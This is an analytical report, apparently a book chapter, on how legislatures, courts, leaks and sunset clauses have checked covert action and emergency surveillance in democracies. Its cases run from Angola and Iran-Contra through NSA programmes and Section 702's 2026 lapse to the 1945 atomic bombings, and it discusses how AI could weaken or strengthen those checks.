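### Angola: Congress cuts off the money

In 1975 Portugal was giving up its colonies, and three movements were fighting for control of Angola. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported the MPLA. Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, wanted to help its two rivals, the FNLA and UNITA, but Hughes–Ryan had just come into force. In February Kissinger said that the administration would authorise no covert operations until it had sorted out the law's new reporting rules.

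The pressure also affected the form of the operation. CIA director William Colby wanted to send cash rather than American weapons. "I'm scared of the Congress on this," he told colleagues that summer. Ford approved the operation in July, and it grew to about $32 million, with arms as well as money. In September Colby told Kissinger they could not do more because, although the committees had received confidential briefings, there would be an uproar if the public learned that American arms were going to Angola. Kissinger said they would have won in 1960, and Colby agreed.

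The overseers knew about the operation for months and let it continue. After the story broke in December 1975, the Senate voted within a week to stop the funds, and the ban became law in February 1976. A broader ban, the Clark Amendment, followed in June and lasted until 1985. Jimmy Carter's officials later wanted to do more for UNITA, but the law restricted them. When they sounded out members of Congress about changing it, someone leaked the conversation, and the White House had to deny that it was seeking permission.

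Angola is probably the best example of a legislature stopping a secret war, and officials complained about Congress so often in private that its influence is hard to doubt. But the operation was already failing, which partly explains the vote. Thousands of Cuban troops had arrived by then, and the American side was losing. The war went on until 2002. Ford's administration relied more on allies, including France and South Africa, whose spending Congress could not forbid, and Carter and Reagan also encouraged other countries to support UNITA.

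A legislature has little power to block a covert operation that needs little from it. In Chile, the army already had its tanks and officers, and the United States kept the opposition going with modest payments. In Angola, the CIA had to ship weapons to a war on another continent and pay for them with money that Congress could withhold.

### Iran-Contra: the reforms under strain

In 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Congress cut the number of committees entitled to reports from eight to two. It also let presidents restrict notice of especially sensitive operations to eight senior members.

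A legislature with access to secrets restrains the government only when its members want to. Congress wanted more covert action in Afghanistan. Charlie Wilson, a Democratic congressman from Texas, used his seat on the subcommittee that controlled defence spending to steer extra money to the rebels, often bypassing the intelligence committees. The administration worried that open enthusiasm in Congress would make its own role harder to deny.

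Nicaragua was different. Reagan's administration was arming the Contras, rebels who were fighting the left-wing Sandinista government. In 1982 the House voted 411 to 0 for a defence bill that barred spending for the purpose of overthrowing that government. Administration officials replied that they were only trying to stop weapons from reaching El Salvador. In 1984 the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbours without properly informing the Senate committee, and its Republican chairman, Barry Goldwater, publicly condemned the agency. Congress then banned military support for the Contras altogether.

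Because of the law, the administration moved the operation from the CIA to the staff of the National Security Council, the president's own foreign policy advisers. Oliver North, a marine officer on that staff, ran a private supply network with donations from Saudi Arabia and wealthy Americans. He added profits from secret missile sales to Iran. Reagan had approved the sales in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon, and in January 1986 he signed a formal authorisation for them and told his officials not to inform Congress. Officials had lied to members of Congress who asked about rumours of the Contra network.

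The intelligence committees did not uncover any of this, though the operation ran for about two years. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the supply planes and captured an American crew member, who talked. A month later a magazine in Beirut reported the arms sales. The reformed system did much better once the facts were out. Congress held televised hearings in 1987, and an independent prosecutor charged 14 people, 11 of whom pleaded guilty or were convicted. An appeals court later threw out the convictions of North and his superior, John Poindexter, because their testimony to Congress, given under a promise of immunity, might have influenced the trials. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others in 1992.

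Nedal and Schramm see the affair as support for their theory, since attention surged and presidents had to accept stricter reporting rules in 1991. It also shows that refusing money, the strongest tool Congress had in Angola, is less effective when a president can get funds elsewhere. The ban lasted barely two years, because Congress had voted to resume military aid to the Contras, this time openly, before the scandal broke.

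### When software does the work

Secrecy has weakened the checks on covert action without removing them, largely because the secrets came out. Officials held back in 1973 and 1975 because they expected leaks. AI-run operations against computer networks or public opinion could make leaks less likely, since they involve no pilots who could be captured, few foreign partners and perhaps only a handful of staff.

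An operation is less likely to be exposed when fewer people know about it. Suppose, using invented figures, that each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it each year, independently of the others. If 100 people know, there is a 95 per cent chance that it comes out within three years. If only ten know, the chance is 26 per cent. A president deciding whether to begin would face the same scandal if caught, but the risk of being caught, which provided most of the restraint, would be much smaller.

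Congress's control of spending would also be a weaker check. Congress could stop the operation in Angola because it needed money for planes and rifles. An influence campaign run on computers the military already owns might never appear as a separate item in a budget. Congress could still outlaw such a campaign, but it would have trouble detecting violations.

Some of these operations already fall outside the rules that followed Chile and Iran-Contra. The 1991 law exempts "traditional military activities" from the reporting requirements for covert action, and in 2018 Congress decided that secret cyber operations by the armed forces qualify. The military reports them to the armed services committees instead, and the president does not have to sign an authorisation for each one. If the armed forces used an AI system to run thousands of small intrusions, this exemption could cover them indefinitely.

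Influence operations are the closest match to the Cold War record. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the American military had used hundreds of fake social media accounts in 2020 and 2021 to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine. The Philippines has an elected government and is a treaty ally, and its people were dying of the disease. The campaign took about three years to become public, and it was small and clumsy compared with what AI could now write. Rovner and colleagues note that technology has made meddling in foreign elections easier, though analysts disagree about whether it works. O'Rourke found that the United States succeeded most often against weak states that were both democracies and allies, which gives some reason for concern. Such countries hold open elections, and many of them would belong to any US-led coalition of democracies.

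Computers can preserve records that people try to destroy. North shredded papers and deleted messages when the scandal broke, but investigators recovered many of the messages from backup tapes of the White House computer system. An AI system could keep a complete log of its instructions and actions, which would give an inspector far more information than Church's staff had. Whether anyone outside the executive could read the log would depend on who held the copies. A law could require agencies to store copies with a court or an inspector who does not answer to the president, but Congress would have to pass it before the operation began, when there was no scandal to draw its attention.

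## Are surveillance powers taken in emergencies given back?

In October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, the US government secretly began surveillance that existing law did not appear to allow. One part, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, ended after 14 years. Another part, wiretapping international calls and emails without individual warrants, became law in 2008 as Section 702. That law expired in June 2026, but the government was still collecting communications under it in December.

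### A secret programme becomes law

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to wiretap international calls and emails that it linked to terrorism, and to collect bulk records of who phoned or emailed whom. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required a special court to approve such wiretaps. Bush instead renewed the order himself about every six weeks. Until 2003 the White House told only one lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, about the programme. It also briefed a few leaders in Congress and the FISA court's presiding judge, none of whom could discuss it with their colleagues.

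The first effective check came when senior officials refused to approve part of the programme. Goldsmith took over the office in October 2003 and concluded that this part had no adequate legal basis. In March 2004 James Comey, standing in for Attorney General John Ashcroft, would not certify it. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature, and he refused too. Bush renewed the order anyway, and agreed to changes only when Comey, the FBI's director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign. The NSA then stopped collecting internet records in bulk. Four months later the FISA court approved the same kind of collection under a different law, and the NSA resumed it.

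The public did not learn of the NSA's wiretapping until December 2005, when *The New York Times* published a story it had held for more than a year at the administration's request. A federal judge ruled the wiretapping unconstitutional in August 2006, but an appeals court threw the case out because the challengers could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. The administration put the wiretapping under the FISA court's supervision in January 2007. When one of the court's judges objected that the wiretapping was too broad, officials asked Congress for a new law.

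Congress passed a temporary law in August 2007 and a longer-lasting one, including Section 702, in July 2008. Under the 2008 law, judges approved the government's general procedures once a year instead of approving each foreign target. The law also protected phone companies from lawsuits over the help they had already given, and it required a court order to target Americans abroad, which the 1978 act had not. Exposure led to more supervision, but the government still had much broader legal power than before the attacks.

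### How phone-record collection ended

The bulk collection of phone records took longer to end. In 2006 the FISA court approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. The court accepted that everyone's phone records met this standard because some of them might turn out to be relevant. Congress renewed the provision twice while many members did not know how the government was using it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the collection, publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly".

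Three months later *The Guardian* published a secret court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, examined the collection. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The closest case involved a San Diego taxi driver who had helped send about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without the programme. Three of the board's five members concluded that the programme was unlawful.

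The leaked order also gave the American Civil Liberties Union standing to sue, because the group was a Verizon customer and could now prove that the NSA had its records. In May 2015 an appeals court agreed with the group that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The provision was due to expire weeks later under a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress let the provision lapse for a day and then passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection.

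| Date | Check that acted | Time since the start | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Refusal by Justice Department officials | 2 years 5 months | Bulk collection of internet records stopped for about four months |
| December 2005 | Press | 4 years 2 months | The public learned of the wiretapping but not of all the bulk collection |
| July 2008 | Congress | 6 years 9 months | Wiretapping gained a legal basis and yearly court review |
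| June 2013 | Leak to the press | 11 years 8 months | The order for phone records became public |
| January 2014 | Oversight board | 12 years 3 months | An official body found the phone programme of little use |
| May 2015 | Appeals court | 13 years 7 months | Judges ruled that Section 215 did not allow it |
| June 2015 | Congress | 13 years 8 months | A new law ended bulk collection that November |

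Under the new system, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA requested those connected to a suspect. It still received more than 500 million call records in 2017. In 2018 it deleted three years of records because the companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It then stopped using the system, and Congress let the legal authority lapse in March 2020.

This is a case of a government giving up an emergency power. But the secret programme outlasted the presidency that began it, and without Snowden it would probably have lasted longer. The power was also easy to give up because it had produced so little. In July 2014 the same oversight board reported that Section 702 was valuable and lawful at its core, and nobody in Congress came close to ending it for another 12 years.

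### Searching for Americans in foreign intelligence

Under Section 702, American companies give intelligence agencies the messages of foreign targets, including those sent to people in the United States. The FBI can then search its share of the collection for an American by name, phone number or email address without a warrant. That share covered about 3 per cent of targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

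| Year | Estimated foreign targets | FBI search terms for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

The FBI had previously run far more searches. The official fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* lists 119,383 for 2022. The figure for 2021 was close to 3 million, and more than half of those searches came from an investigation into attempts to hack infrastructure. A court opinion released in 2023 described about 278,000 improper searches over several years. Agents had searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

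Most of the fall came after the FBI tightened its own rules under pressure from the court and before Congress acted. In April 2024 Congress wrote many of those rules into law. Agents had to record a reason for each search, and they could no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, with limited exceptions. An amendment requiring a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The same law widened Section 702 to cover drug trafficking, the vetting of foreign travellers and more kinds of business. In February 2025 the FISA court rejected the government's first application to use the drugs provision because the rules protecting Americans were too loose. It approved a revised version seven weeks later.

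Congress renewed FISA Section 702 for only two years, whereas earlier renewals had lasted more than five (Marquis 2025, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*). Supporters thought the reforms had solved the main problem. House Intelligence Committee Democrats put the FBI's compliance above 99 per cent in both 2024 and 2025.

A compliance rate can cover only recorded searches. According to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, Justice Department overseers discovered in August 2024 that an FBI "filtering" tool let agents run searches of the data that were not counted. In March 2026 the FISA court ordered several agencies to rebuild such tools, according to administration talking points described in The American Prospect (2026). Demand Progress, another campaign group, said the government had not kept an audit trail. The official figures can also overcount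 searches about Americans, because if one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50.

The court's opinion was still secret when senators voted on renewal. In a letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) wrote that the opinion described serious abuses, and that the number of searches in the category covering politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025. The FBI would not say why. The increase could have had an innocent cause, such as threats against politicians, but outsiders could not check.

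A majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board criticised the NSA's phone records programme in 2014 and in 2023 recommended court approval for searches on Americans. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one Republican and no quorum. A judge ruled two of the removals unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. The board still issued a report in September 2025, without an independent majority. The report found that the agencies had updated their privacy policies as a 2022 executive order required.

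Ordinary courts have been slower still. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man arrested in 2011 on his way to join a militant group, learned only in 2014, after pleading guilty, that the case against him drew on Section 702 surveillance. In December 2024, 13 years after his arrest, a judge ruled that agents had needed a warrant to search the data for information about him. Just Security describes this as the first ruling of its kind. The judge let the evidence stand because the agents had acted in good faith. Few people get as far as he did. By ODNI's count, the government told defendants in only six criminal proceedings in 2025 that it meant to use certain FISA information.

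### The law expires and collection continues

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House wanted to renew it unchanged for 18 months, but 20 Republicans joined nearly all the Democrats to stop them. Congress instead extended it to 30 April and then to 12 June. According to the watchdog group POGO, Wyden used the second extension to get the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to ask the administration to declassify the March opinion within 15 days. The administration missed the deadline.

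By early June a three-year renewal of Section 702 with moderate reforms looked possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had used his housing post to attack the president's perceived enemies and had no obvious qualifications for intelligence work. Democrats who had long supported the law refused to renew it while Pulte was the choice. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218.

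Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, on what Pulte could do with searches on Americans: "It's a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Himes, who had defended the programme for years, was acting on distrust of the person who would hold the power. His objection suggests that much of the earlier support for the programme had rested on trust rather than on the safeguards in the law.

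Section 702 was repealed automatically at the end of 12 June, but collection continued. The law's transition rules keep any existing court order in force until it expires, and the FISA court had approved another year of collection in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies still had to comply and kept their protection from lawsuits. A company that refused risked a fine of $250,000 a day, according to the Brennan Center's Elizabeth Goitein in Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Himes warned that no court had tested the argument for continuing collection, but the FISA court had upheld similar wording in 2008, after the temporary law of 2007 expired.

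The approval runs until 17 March 2027, so the government can keep using the power for nine months after the law expired under its sunset clause. After that, it would generally need an order for each target, with evidence that the person was an agent of a foreign power. It could not realistically do this for 350,000 people.

The administration might look for another way to collect the intelligence. A week before the repeal, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees, asked it to identify the intelligence it would lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap "in a lawful and constitutional manner". In 2001 a president bypassed the law on his own initiative, whereas this time two senior legislators invited the executive to find a substitute for a law that their own chamber had declined to renew.

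### The renewal effort since the November election

Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but the old Congress sits until January, and supporters of Section 702 want it to renew the law before then. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, hopes to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Himes wants to hurry because "it's going to be a very different 702" if the new Congress writes it. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA have also asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay endangers lives.

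Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) reports that 27 organisations urged congressional leaders on 12 November to keep the renewal of FISA Section 702 out of the defence bill. They want a warrant requirement and an open vote. Wyden says he has never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still listed it as open on 4 December.

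The sunset clause has given Congress more power over the Section 702 programme than any lawsuit has. It forced repeated votes, and opponents used one of them to demand information. But the clause works only if members are willing to let a useful power lapse, and the security agencies have a strong argument against that. They say more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. Even a warrant requirement would cover only searches for Americans' communications, leaving foreigners abroad as exposed to surveillance as before.

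### The pattern in other democracies

France also kept versions of its emergency powers, and did so publicly. After gunmen killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency that let police search homes and put people under house arrest without a judge's approval. Within weeks, officials used it to put climate activists under house arrest during a UN summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and police made more than 4,000 searches. It ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a counterterrorism law moved versions of its main powers into ordinary law.

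The new versions were narrower. Police needed a judge's approval to search a home, and officials could restrict a suspect to a town rather than a house. The powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021. As with Section 702, the legislature gave back part of the power and kept the rest under added supervision.

Britain's security agencies had secretly collected communications records in bulk for more than a decade before ministers admitted it in November 2015. A tribunal ruled in October 2016 that the secret collection had been unlawful, and Parliament authorised bulk collection the following month. Germany's constitutional court gave foreigners more protection than any American court has when it ruled in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service had to respect the privacy of people abroad. The German parliament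 then rewrote the law to strengthen oversight but kept the surveillance.

Governments did give back some of the surveillance powers they took during the Covid pandemic. Norway stopped its contact-tracing app in June 2020, two months after launch, and deleted the data after the privacy regulator objected. Israel let its domestic security service track the phones of infected people in March 2020. Within six weeks the Supreme Court ruled that the tracking needed a proper law, and a year after the tracking began, the court sharply restricted it. In both countries the public knew about the surveillance from the start, and the emergency had a clear end. Neither was true of the American programmes after 2001, and neither might be true of a race with China over AI.

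In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, if 4 democracies in 100 would otherwise begin to decline in a given year, 7 would do so in an emergency and the other 93 would not. It is hard to tell whether states of emergency cause the erosion, because the wars and riots that lead governments to declare them can damage democracy by themselves, and a leader who already wants more power may declare one to get it.

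In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*, Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that more people die in natural disasters of a given severity where the constitution grants the government more emergency powers. If those powers helped governments respond, fewer people should die. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The countries they compared are very different, and differences other than their constitutions could account for some of the result, but it gives no support to the idea that governments use emergency powers mainly to respond to emergencies.

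### AI surveillance in democracies and autocracies

Democracies have adopted AI surveillance at least as readily as autocracies. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, indexes the use of facial recognition, "smart city" camera networks and predictive policing in 176 countries. At least 75 used one or more of these, including 51 per cent of liberal democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Feldstein's 2022 update found such surveillance in 97 of 179 countries.

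The index records whether a country has the technology, not how its police use it. Many democracies are rich and can afford more cameras. Reporters and public contracts also make a system in London much easier to discover than one in a dictatorship. The figures show that democracies do not avoid these tools, but they cannot show that democracies use them to repress people.

Later research found larger differences between regimes. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman reported in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions. Feldstein and Brian Kot counted 44 autocracies and 30 democracies that bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data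 from phones between 2011 and 2023.

Governments differ even more in how they use the results. According to leaked Chinese documents, a policing database flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps. Nothing in the record of Section 702 resembles this. When the FBI improperly searches an American's messages, it violates that person's privacy and perhaps the Constitution, but the person almost always remains free. Courts that can release prisoners and lawyers who can reach them appear to protect people from detention much better than from surveillance.

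Democracies are also turning temporary AI surveillance powers into lasting ones. In 2023 France allowed AI software to analyse camera footage of crowds for the Paris Olympics, as an experiment ending in March 2025. Parliament later voted to extend it to 2027. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension because legislators had attached it to an unrelated bill on transport safety. The government then put the extension into a bill for the next Winter Olympics.

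### When reading everything becomes cheap

For most of the period since 2001, the agencies could collect far more messages than their staff could read, so the shortage of readers protected people whom the law did not. In a 2012 case about a tracking device on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy had once been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that a covert team in cars cost about $275 an hour, while a GPS device used for 28 days cost 36 cents an hour.

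AI reduces the labor of reading messages, much as GPS reduced the labor of following people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the 350,000 foreign targets produces 100 messages a day and an analyst can read 500. Reading them all would take 70,000 analysts. If the messages average 200 words and AI can process a million words for a dollar, processing them all would cost about $7,000 a day. The agencies would need no new collection powers, but AI would read every message from an American to a target, most of which nobody read before.

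The rules on Section 702 apply mainly to searches for a particular American, so they fit AI analysis poorly. An official might instead ask an AI system which people in the data are organising protests against an arms shipment. The answer could include hundreds of Americans' names even though the question included none. That might or might not count as a search on an American, depending on how lawyers read the rules, and the dispute over the FBI's filtering tool shows how long agents can use software before anyone decides. The official count might not show the change either. ODNI counts each search term once, however many times the FBI uses it, so an AI system that checked one senator's email address every hour would add one to the year's total. An article on Just Security argues that using large language models for foreign intelligence erodes the rules that protect Americans.

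The government can get much of the most revealing information without Section 702, because American companies sell records of where phones have been, what people browse and what they buy. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) cites reporting from 2020 that the military bought location data from ordinary phone apps. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

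Buying data was less dangerous when nobody could analyse it on a large scale. An analyst with a file of phone locations could work out in an afternoon whether one person attended a union meeting or sees a psychiatrist, and an AI system could do the same for everyone in the file. Recordings made in public raise the same problem, since police have not usually needed a warrant to watch a street. In 2021, however, a federal appeals court ruled 8 to 7 that Baltimore had violated the Constitution by photographing most of the city from aeroplanes and letting police trace people's movements over several days. The city had already ended the programme by then. The majority treated the analysis of many lawful observations as a search in itself. If the Supreme Court adopted that reasoning, it would close much of the gap that Amodei worries about.

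Using AI to analyse more people also produces more mistakes. If 1,000 of 260 million American adults were plotting terrorism, a system that screened them all and was right 99 per cent of the time about both plotters and everyone else would find 990 plotters and wrongly flag about 2.6 million other people. Only about one in 2,600 of the people it flagged would be a plotter. A government that acted on such a list would do enormous harm without intending to. The list would also include many of the government's critics, giving it a pretext to investigate them if it wanted one.

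Overseers could use AI too. Justice Department lawyers review samples of the FBI's searches, because nobody has had time to examine every search and the reason the agent gave for it. A court or a restored oversight board could use an AI system to examine them all and compare them with the agents' case files. This would improve compliance more than giving agents another round of training. The system would need complete records of every search, including those that agents run through other tools.

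The Section 702 renewal is the next opportunity to write such rules. In a letter published in June by the privacy group EPIC (2026), campaigners complained that several proposals to renew the law lacked real protection against "warrantless and AI-powered mass surveillance". They favoured three other bills, already in Congress, that would renew it with major reforms. One of these, Wyden's, would require a warrant to read Americans' communications and to buy their sensitive data. Neither requirement would limit how the government uses AI on information it has lawfully obtained, such as footage from a public street.

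## Have democracies held back with decisive weapons?

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, which makes those four years the closest precedent for a decisive lead in AI. The American government destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but it did not bomb the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bombs with which to retaliate. Whether this counts as restraint depends largely on what the bombs could have achieved.

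### Burning cities before the atomic bomb

On the day Germany invaded Poland in 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt urged the governments going to war not to bomb civilians and called such bombing "inhuman barbarism". Less than six years later, American bombers burned much of Tokyo in a single night and killed about 100,000 people.

Britain had turned to bombing cities earlier. An official study in 1941 found that only about a third of the bombers recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. At night, crews could not reliably hit anything smaller than a town. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told them to concentrate on undermining the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The firestorm in Hamburg in July 1943 killed more than 30,000 people, and the raids on Dresden in February 1945 killed about 25,000. By August 1945 American bombers had burned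 more than 60 Japanese cities.

Parliament sat throughout the war, but ministers assured it that the bombers were aiming at military and industrial targets. In February 1944 George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, attacked the policy in the House of Lords and found little support. After Dresden, a news agency reported that Allied commanders had adopted "terror bombing", and Winston Churchill drafted a note questioning raids whose real purpose was terror. The air staff objected, so he withdrew it and sent a milder one. American newspapers reported the burning of Tokyo, and few readers protested. Downes's account of wars of attrition would predict this, since voters wanted to win quickly and lose few of their own soldiers.

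Messer (1985) points out that the firestorms made the atomic bombings look less of a departure than they were. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, later defended the atomic bomb in his memoirs as "our least abhorrent choice", partly because it had stopped the fire raids (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2010). But his own government was carrying out those raids and could have ended them at any time.

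### Who knew about the bomb

Most members of Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing it. At first the War Department took the money from other army accounts. In 1944 it needed more, so officials briefed seven or eight congressional leaders, who hid $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who searched the archives, told Statecraft in *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that she found no real debate about the bill in either house.

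By February 1945 some members of Congress were suspicious, because the Manhattan Project employed 120,000 people and constituents were talking about it. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described the problem to Stimson in a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). Two weeks earlier, officials had told a House subcommittee in closed session that they had spent $1.2 billion, then declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee didn't object. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan who looked for waste in military spending, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson proposed to satisfy him with a breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing. Engel eventually toured the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but he was asking about waste. Nobody in Congress outside the small group of leaders was in a position to ask what the weapon was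 for.

As head of a Senate committee on war spending, Harry Truman had also tried to look into the project, but he backed off at Stimson's request. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death made him president. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, notes that the briefing paper Truman read that day was written on the assumption that the United States would use the bomb on Japan.

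Stimson then set up the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists with no member of Congress, to advise on the weapon. On 31 May the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested a demonstration that might persuade Japan to surrender. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, the others feared that the bomb might fail, that Japan might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that a warning would remove the bomb's shock value. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, includes notes of the meeting that record agreement on targeting a war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The historian Barton Bernstein reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing.

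Several people objected. Two days before that meeting, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had suggested attacking a purely military target first, such as a naval base, and then warning civilians to leave any city that would be attacked next. A committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) reached Washington on 12 June, but according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, an aide falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town. Stimson may never have read it. A panel of four senior physicists, including Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and the Interim Committee agreed with them on 21 June. In July, the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition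 to Truman, but it never reached him.

Britain was the only party outside the American government with a formal veto over the use of the atomic bomb. Under a 1943 agreement, neither Britain nor the United States could use the bomb on a third country without the other's consent. The minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945) record that a British field marshal gave Britain's consent at a meeting on 4 July.

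### What the president decided

Stimson and Marshall approved the order to bomb, which their staff sent out on 25 July. It named four possible targets and told the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman did not sign it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later described the president's part as "one of noninterference".

The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman realised Hiroshima was a city only after the attack, and had no warning that a second bomb would follow. In an interview with Thomas (2026), published as *Q&A*, Wellerstein says he was convinced by Truman's journal from July, which describes the target as "a purely military one". On this reading, Stimson had persuaded Truman to spare Kyoto, Japan's old capital, and Truman thought he was choosing a military base over a city. Hiroshima did contain an army headquarters, but about 300,000 people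 also lived there. Wellerstein calls this an interpretation, and other historians think Truman knew more. If he is right, the elected official responsible for the attack did not know the most important fact about it, though nobody had classified that fact to keep it from him.

The two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. On 10 August, the day after the second fell on Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote back that nobody was to drop it without "express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids".

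Truman's revulsion seems to have been real, but a pause also made diplomatic sense because Japan had offered to surrender that morning. By 14 August, with no final answer from Tokyo, he was telling a British diplomat that he had "no alternative" but to order a third atomic attack, according to National Geographic (2020). Hundreds of American bombers attacked Japan with ordinary bombs that day.

Only individual conscience restrained anyone in 1945, and it saved few lives. Stimson kept Kyoto off the target list because he was fond of the city, but planners replaced it with Nagasaki. No institution tried to stop the attacks, and openness probably would not have helped. When Senator Richard Russell heard about Hiroshima, he urged Truman to keep bombing until Japan begged for peace. That August, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the two bombings (Stanford News, 2017). In a poll later that year,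 nearly a quarter wished their country had dropped many more bombs before Japan could surrender.

Criticism grew as people learned what the bombs had done. The Federal Council of Churches called the attacks "morally indefensible", as American Heritage recounts, and in August 1946 *The New Yorker* gave an entire issue to John Hersey's account of six survivors. In 2015, 45 per cent of Americans still thought the bombings had been right, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

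### How strong was the monopoly?

The United States had only a handful of nuclear bombs in 1946, but its arsenal grew rapidly from 1948. The official figures, which the Department of Energy (1993) declassified after the Cold War, and an alternative series in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) both show this pattern, though the official figures are lower.

| Year | Official count | Alternative series |
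|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The force was weaker than even these numbers suggest. The bombs were stored in pieces, and a team of several dozen people needed about two days to assemble one. In 1948 the air force had only about 30 aircraft able to carry them, and these planes needed bases in Britain or elsewhere abroad to reach most Soviet targets. When Stalin blockaded Berlin that June, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

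An American war plan from December 1948 called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more bombs than the United States had. In May 1949, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that such an attack might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. But the committee did not think the attack would stop the Red Army from overrunning western Europe or make the Soviet Union surrender.

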